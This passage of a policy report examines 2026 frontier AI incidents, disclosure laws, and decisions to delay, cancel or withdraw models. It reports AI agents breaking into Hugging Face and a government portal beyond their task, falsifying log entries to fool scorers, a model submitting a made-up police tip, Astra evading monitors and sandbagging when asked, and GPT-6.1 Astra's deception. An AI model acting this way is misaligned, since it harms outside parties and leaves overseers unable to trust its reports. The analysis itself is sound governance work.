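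OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident, so this is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one.

### METR's outside investigation

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment from the company. They published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report.

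*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Once it was under way, over 90% of the agents then active on the message board took part, even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

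The investigators also corrected part of OpenAI's first account. OpenAI had written on July 21 that the models broke in to get test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. This matters for prevention because keeping answers off the internet would do little to stop agents that already have them and are trying to deceive the scorer.

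About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications were small, and in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring software rather than people. But anyone investigating an incident like this depends on the logs, and now has to check whether they are genuine.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent. But they examined the agents much more than the company. Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, so it left out the sightings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's response and planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, nothing important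 to their conclusions had been removed.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI has answered part of that question in its own report, but no outsider has checked the answer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for independent investigations into whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to supply basic facts sooner.

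### How long other disclosures took

Other incidents took longer to come to light. The table counts the time from the incident itself because the companies have not always said when they first noticed it.

| Incident | When it happened | When those affected or the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |
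| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government heard in September |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | July | About two months later; Anthropic's public report came on October 9 |
| Altered model at Prime Intellect | November 8–10 | Public notice on November 19 |

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A gap of up to three months can mean that a company withheld the news or was not monitoring for incidents. Either way, the government that owned the portal could not check what the agent had touched or close the entry point until someone told it.

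Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during tests or internal work. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension took nothing away from customers, but Anthropic had to give up tests that needed the live web.

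In one of those cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up a tip about unsolved murders and submitted it to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, but Fortune reported that the police still found the delay unacceptable.

Sometimes someone other than the developer discloses an incident. Mission Local cites a Reuters investigation that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, when agents hijacked a German website.

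The case at Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and runs open-weight models for customers, was an attack by an outsider. Someone replaced the copy of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash behind one of its services with a version altered to remove refusals. It stayed there for 53 hours. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) gives the results of three standard tests of whether a model turns down harmful requests:

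| Test | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The altered copy matched the original on tests of ability, so a customer using it for ordinary work would have had little reason to suspect anything. Prime Intellect contacted the customers concerned and advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review its outputs from those days. The company could not do that review itself because it keeps no record of requests. Many customers want that privacy, but without records nobody can now establish whether anyone used the altered model to do harm. A 30-day retention rule like the one Anthropic applies to its strongest models would have preserved the evidence.

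The public notice's web page contains an instruction to search engines not to list it, so people whom Prime Intellect did not contact were unlikely to come across it.

### Legal duties to report

A developer that publishes nothing about a security incident may still have to report it to a government. The main reporting duties aimed at frontier AI are in California, New York and the European Union.

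| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | An incident defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
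| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, lists four kinds. Two, tampering with or stealing a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if someone is injured or killed. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe.

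At a hearing on August 10 Jonathan Snow, an official of the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". He was plainly right about the first three categories, since nobody was hurt and nobody has reported damage on that scale. The fourth is more arguable. It exempts deception during a test designed to elicit that deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exemption may not apply. Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified transcripts 16 days after the hearing. Even so, it would be difficult to show that small edits aimed at scoring software had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, as this category requires.

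Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover the German website or the further incidents at Anthropic and Meta that had become public by early September. The Medicare breach and the false police tip would almost certainly fall outside the law, because neither is known to have injured anyone.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The vetoed bill would also have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI had opposed that bill, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

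A report under SB 53 would not necessarily have informed the public. The section on reporting, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. The penalty is also modest. It applies to large frontier developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and SB 53 defines these as having more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one violation costs at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's November lawsuit relied on its law against unfair business practices rather than SB 53.

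New York's legislature started with a broader definition of a reportable incident. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* quotes the earlier bill as covering incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's sponsor said this could include events that had not yet harmed anyone. An incident in which agents escaped a test and broke into another company would have had a good chance of qualifying. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late to cover any of the 2026 cases.

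Europe's rules fit the Hugging Face case best. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's first report was due by July 25, five days after it linked its agents to the attack.

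OpenAI could reply that the act covers models on the European market and its research model was never on one. That argument is harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents also broke into Hugging Face's servers. The Medicare breach might also count as a cybersecurity breach, but it is less clear that European officials need to be told about an intrusion confined to Australia. A false tip that ended up in a spam folder is unlikely to qualify as serious. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only on August 2, 2026, after the break-in.

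None of the three laws appears to cover the swap at Prime Intellect. They put the duty on the company that develops a model, and Prime Intellect was only hosting DeepSeek's. California's law counts unauthorised changes to a model's weights as an incident only if someone is injured or killed. Prime Intellect told its customers about the swap voluntarily.

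## Delaying or cancelling a release

A developer that finds a danger before a model is public can delay or cancel its release without taking anything away from customers. OpenAI did this twice in 2026. In August it delayed a model called Astra because it might be too good at hacking. In September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had misbehaved in tests. OpenAI had a published threshold for hacking ability but no published pass mark for behaviour, so outsiders have much less basis for judging the cancellation than the delay.

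### Thresholds set in advance

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards before development or release can continue. It lets a company decide how to handle a dangerous model before it has one and before a launch date gives it a reason to play down the danger.

OpenAI first published such a policy in December 2023. The version that applied to Astra, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is meant for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the High level in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. One reason is that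 a model able to break into well-defended systems might also break into OpenAI's own.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

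The weak point is the word "specified", because OpenAI could end a halt by writing the missing standards itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the framework sets out standards for High models but leaves those for Critical models to be written later. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided it announces the change and stays more protective than the rival.

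Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In the revised policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it "could result in a world that is less safe". This worry is reasonable when less careful rivals are close behind, but such competition also tempts a company to skip a pause it needs. Under the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have made the main decisions. The board can change the rules after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

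The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must approve the case before general release. For models with the most advanced AI research abilities, the review also covers large-scale use by the company's own staff. None of the three companies needs an outsider's consent to decide that a model is safe enough or to amend its framework.

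### How OpenAI delayed Astra

On August 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for about $2,000 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). On the evening of August 6, the company concluded from new test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

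OpenAI was not yet sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, but it acted as if the model had. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company taking the same approach with earlier models. The August 7 post explained the threshold and the new precautions but gave no test scores, so readers could not tell how close Astra was to the threshold.

During the delay, OpenAI paused only the internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Some of Astra's training had already stopped for two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

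By August 18, many Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned one stayed on hold. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, including everyday use by its own staff, which added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The company restarted the large run on August 28 but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

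Whether this counts as the halt the framework demands depends on how one reads the rule. OpenAI appears to have treated its new security requirements as the missing Critical standard, which allowed work to continue wherever they were in place. The wording permits that, but it meant OpenAI was writing the standard after a model had come close enough to need it, when every week of delay was expensive. A framework is supposed to keep a company from having to write standards under that pressure.

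On September 1, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and gave much more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit chain, an attack that combines several weaknesses. OpenAI began reporting both flaws to the software's maintainers.

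In tests led by human experts, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer itself. In a hardened operating system, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These results closely match the first definition of Critical, except for the word "many". OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system, so readers had to trust its claim that the ability extended to many systems.

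The added safeguards addressed both people misusing Astra and Astra attacking something on its own. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on its classifiers and later detection for requests the model failed to refuse. It also made Astra more cautious with accounts it considered high-risk.

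To test whether Astra would attack systems on its own, OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and planted targets it could attack instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its commercial safeguards, attacked these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test with the July incident in mind, and a model that passes it could still misbehave in a new way.

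OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A limited set of organisations in its Daybreak security programme got access first, with paying users and programmers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers initially got the strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would hinder defenders by blocking some legitimate security work. Monitoring could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

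The release came 27 days after the August warning. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that time was delay, because the company had not announced a release date.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors partly rely on, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do poor work without being noticed, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. However, it evaded the monitors mostly when testers asked it to, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

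Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the system card, the technical report published with the model, did not always explain its tests properly. For one internal test of false answers, it did not even give the number of questions. OpenAI also changed some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, less than three weeks after launch. The system card's change log (OpenAI, 2026) shows that the company added Astra's results on the new versions on September 22. Publishing the revision was good practice, but the company had made its release decision using the older tests.

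### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would carry out without human help. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

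Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Jain also linked the problem to the model's main selling point, its greater persistence in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

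These failings make an agent more dangerous because a user who leaves it to work alone for hours relies on its report of what it did. If the agent exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions, the user may not learn of the damage in time to undo it.

The Preparedness Framework covers this kind of problem in much less detail than hacking. Its thresholds measure a model's capabilities, not the behavioural tendencies that caused GPT-6.1 Astra to fail. Once a model reaches High or Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to consider its tendency to undermine safeguards, including by deception, but gives no score at which deception rules out a release. On August 18 OpenAI had announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but it did not publish a pass mark for that either.

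OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card or detailed scores for the cancelled model. The public evidence is mainly Jain's account. A developer has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so what Jain reported is probably accurate. But without the scores, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the bar.

Press reports disagreed on whether this was a delay or a cancellation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press report published by NPR, called it a delay. But Ray and CBS News reported that OpenAI had decided not to release the model, so "cancellation" is the better word.

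### How far the decisions were voluntary

No known law or order required OpenAI to delay Astra or cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company was under pressure from its own rules, a recent accident, politicians and customers, and each of these affects how much choice it had.

The company's own rule had some legal backing. OpenAI publishes the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. It uses the same definition of dangerous hacking ability as the Preparedness Framework and rules out deploying a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. SB 53 allows the state to fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. OpenAI may rewrite the policy, but it must follow whatever version is in force. The instruction to halt development, however, comes from the Preparedness Framework, a separate account of OpenAI's approach that may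 go beyond what the law requires.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was already rewriting that second document because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been theoretical. The changes OpenAI described would add safeguards, but a company that can rewrite its rule during a case can also weaken it, as Anthropic had done with its pause commitment six months earlier.

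The Hugging Face break-in probably mattered as much as the framework. OpenAI told Axios that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, but it paused training in July, before anyone there had concluded that Astra might be Critical. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

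In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed its own pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that, after three incidents disclosed in July, the company had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. Anthropic had already given up its formal promise to pause, so its decision also suggests that a frightening incident can slow a company down even without a strict rule.

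Officials knew about the Astra delay, but there is no sign that they asked for it. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. By contrast, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Still, OpenAI had good reason to show that it could restrain itself, because the administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed companies on it that same week. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting on AI, but it was responding to a Wall Street Journal report, which may explain the timing better than the meeting does.

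TechSpot asked how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the slowdown. The Sanders post it reproduced is dated August 10, three days after OpenAI announced the delay, so that post can't explain the original decision. It could have affected how OpenAI presented its wider slowdown on August 18.

OpenAI had commercial reasons both for and against holding back a release. It wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", and a late model gives customers time to try a competitor's. But an agent that lies about its work is a poor product, and another break-in could have cost OpenAI more than a few weeks of sales. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was relatively cheap because OpenAI still had new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Neither decision shows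 what OpenAI would do if a delay left it clearly behind a rival.

### Delay as publicity

Sceptics see another commercial motive, since a company that says its model may be too powerful to release is also advertising it. Critics made this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, and Bruce Schneier made a similar one about Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public. Astra's timeline could be read the same way. OpenAI promoted the model's mathematical results on August 2, warned of its hacking ability five days later, and launched it in September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

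Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud "that we are erring on the side of caution" in a comment quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. He described the aim as sharing Astra with defenders safely. An employee's comment doesn't prove the company's motives, but OpenAI's actions support his account. It stopped work that it wanted to continue and accepted a large monitoring bill. If it had wanted only publicity, it could have issued the warning and continued the training runs.

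Not all investors think such warnings are good for business. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that some Anthropic investors had wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his talk of danger, while another considered the company's warnings credible. The article also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. These findings confirm the general danger of models acting on their own, but they do not show whether Astra deserved its Critical rating.

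The publicity explanation fits the August delay much better than the September cancellation. Calling a model "too good at hacking" makes it sound capable, and security companies may want to buy it for that reason. But customers are supposed to trust an agent with their email and code, and they are less likely to do so if it is described as "deceptive and inclined to exceed its instructions". A newspaper also broke that story before OpenAI announced it. The two previously unknown flaws offer a partial check on Astra's hacking ability that doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, because independent experts can judge how serious they were once the maintainers have fixed them and published the details.

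## Withdrawing a released model by the developer's own choice

Withdrawing a released model takes it away from people who already use it. Developers regularly retire old models but have seldom withdrawn a current one by choice. The best-known withdrawals followed offensive, false or flattering answers rather than a security finding.

A developer retires an ageing model because it has a newer one to sell and wants the computing power back, so it can set a date and give customers time to move. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. A developer withdraws or rolls back a model because something has gone wrong, and customers may get no notice. Retiring a model can still cause trouble. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many of them complained.

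### Five removals

| Model | Trigger | Time from release to removal | What the company removed | What stayed or came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Twitter users got the chatbot to post racist messages | 16 hours | The whole chatbot | It reappeared briefly by accident a week later |
| Meta's Galactica, 2022 | Invented scientific papers and biased text | 3 days | The public demonstration site | The weights stayed available |
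| Google's Gemini, 2024 | Historically false pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 | About 3 weeks | Pictures of people | They began to return after six months, for paying users first |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2025 | An update that flattered users | 3 days | The updated version | The previous version replaced it |
| Google's Gemma, 2025 | False accusations against a US senator | About 20 months after the first Gemma models | Access through one Google website | Programmers' access and downloaded copies stayed |

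Only Tay was withdrawn completely, less than a day after its release. In the other cases, the company removed something narrower than the whole product. Google withdrew one feature of Gemini for half a year, but the chatbot kept answering questions and writing text, so most customers had no reason to leave.

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update is the clearest example of a rollback. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit this flattery. The next day it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

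OpenAI explained a few days later why its testing had missed the fault. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often reward answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The new version did well on the standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's manner felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and relied on the test and trial results. It promised to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, and did so with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

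Google's decision to withdraw Gemma was quicker and more political. The company pulled the model from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, hours after Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter about Gemma's false claims of sexual misconduct (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended (quoted in TechRadar, *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter*). Developers could still reach the model through the API (Android Authority, 2025, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*). One senator can't order a company to remove a model, so Google made this choice itself, though under pressure.

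In a second letter, published by her office (2025), Senator Blackburn rejected Google's argument that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough, and wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. That figure probably counts downloads rather than people, but her point holds, because Google had closed only one way of reaching an open-weight model that was already on many other computers.

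### Security findings have led to restrictions instead

None of the five removals followed a security finding. In the 2026 episodes that come closest to such a withdrawal, the model stayed available. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 after agents using a version of it broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5 when asked. In January, xAI restricted image generation by its Grok chatbot after users had made sexualised pictures of women and children. xAI was responding to real harm, but it removed only part of one feature, and regulators in several countries were already involved.

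On December 8 Anthropic announced that it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, noted that the decision followed reports of pressure from the National Security Agency, the US intelligence agency responsible for codebreaking. Despite a warning that AI discoveries affected encryption in current use, Anthropic kept Claude available for other work.

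In none of these cases did a developer choose to take a widely used model offline over a security finding. Publicity probably explains part of the difference. When a chatbot insults people, everyone can see it, and people share more screenshots the longer it stays online. Usually only the company and whoever reported it know about a new jailbreak, so the company can work on a fix without explaining itself publicly. Attackers would also learn from a withdrawal announcement that the bypass is worth looking for.

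### What a withdrawal costs

The dependence on AI models that worried O'Brien and colleagues in 2023 has since grown. By 2026 businesses were running coding tools, support desks and security products on these models. A business can't quickly replace one model with another, because it may have tested its software only with the first, and the substitute may answer in a different format or fail at a task the old one handled.

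Withdrawing a model could cost its developer a lot of revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, or about $180 million a day across all its products. Withdrawing one model would cost less, because some customers would switch to another Claude model, but a developer's newest model is often the one customers are paying for.

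When a developer withdraws a model, its rivals' models stay available. Cloutier and colleagues judged that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Fireworks, a company that hosts such models, was processing twice as much text a day as OpenAI's API had in late March. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that an open-weight model scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index, at 30% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in that comparison, but customers can check the prices themselves.

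A withdrawal also gives customers a reason to switch permanently to open-weight models, because nobody else can switch off a copy they run themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as a benefit of open weights. If customers leave, the developer loses their revenue and can no longer monitor them, and some will move to models with weaker safeguards.

A developer can instead repair the safeguards while the model runs. It can add a classifier, change the model's instructions or ban an account without interrupting other users, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-4o's flattery a day before the rollback. This is usually the sensible choice for a narrow jailbreak. It is much less safe for a universal jailbreak that the developer can't yet block, because attackers can use the model until the repair is finished. Withdrawing the model for a few days would then protect people even if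 a rival had a similar one, since attackers would need a working jailbreak for the rival's model too.

### Open weights can't be recalled

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have these options. It can delete the download page and close its own API, but other people can keep their copies and pass them on. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the loss of control is permanent, and that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training.

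Users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards with little effort. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but they acknowledged that the model could also help defenders.

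The remaining option is to weaken the dangerous skill before publishing the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on October 23, 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stages that turn a general text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Moonshot noticed that hacking ability rose steadily with more of this training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

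Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. In its test, an agent received a program's source code, the program itself and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent had three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

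| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Few developers publish this kind of comparison. Finding and exploiting software flaws draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so a company can't completely remove that ability without making the model worse at programming. Someone with enough money and expertise could also train the missing material back in.

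Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more limited goal than making the model safe, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Because this standard is relative, every stronger closed model raises the level of hacking ability that Moonshot can publish. Moonshot may also have been influenced by the Chinese government, which had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before.

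For 12 days Moonshot offered the model only through its own apps and API, and could still have withdrawn it. It published the weights on November 4. A month later AISI tested K3.1 Pro on simulated corporate networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first open-weight model to reach that level. On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted users, completed it in two. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The results show that an open-weight model with part of its security training removed can match one that its developer considers too dangerous for the public. They don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company, because the networks had no human defenders.

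### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models depend on what researchers measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the intervening 29 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a policy that restrained only American developers of open-weight models would not currently widen the overall gap.

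The gap in hacking is wider.

| Researchers | What they compared | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
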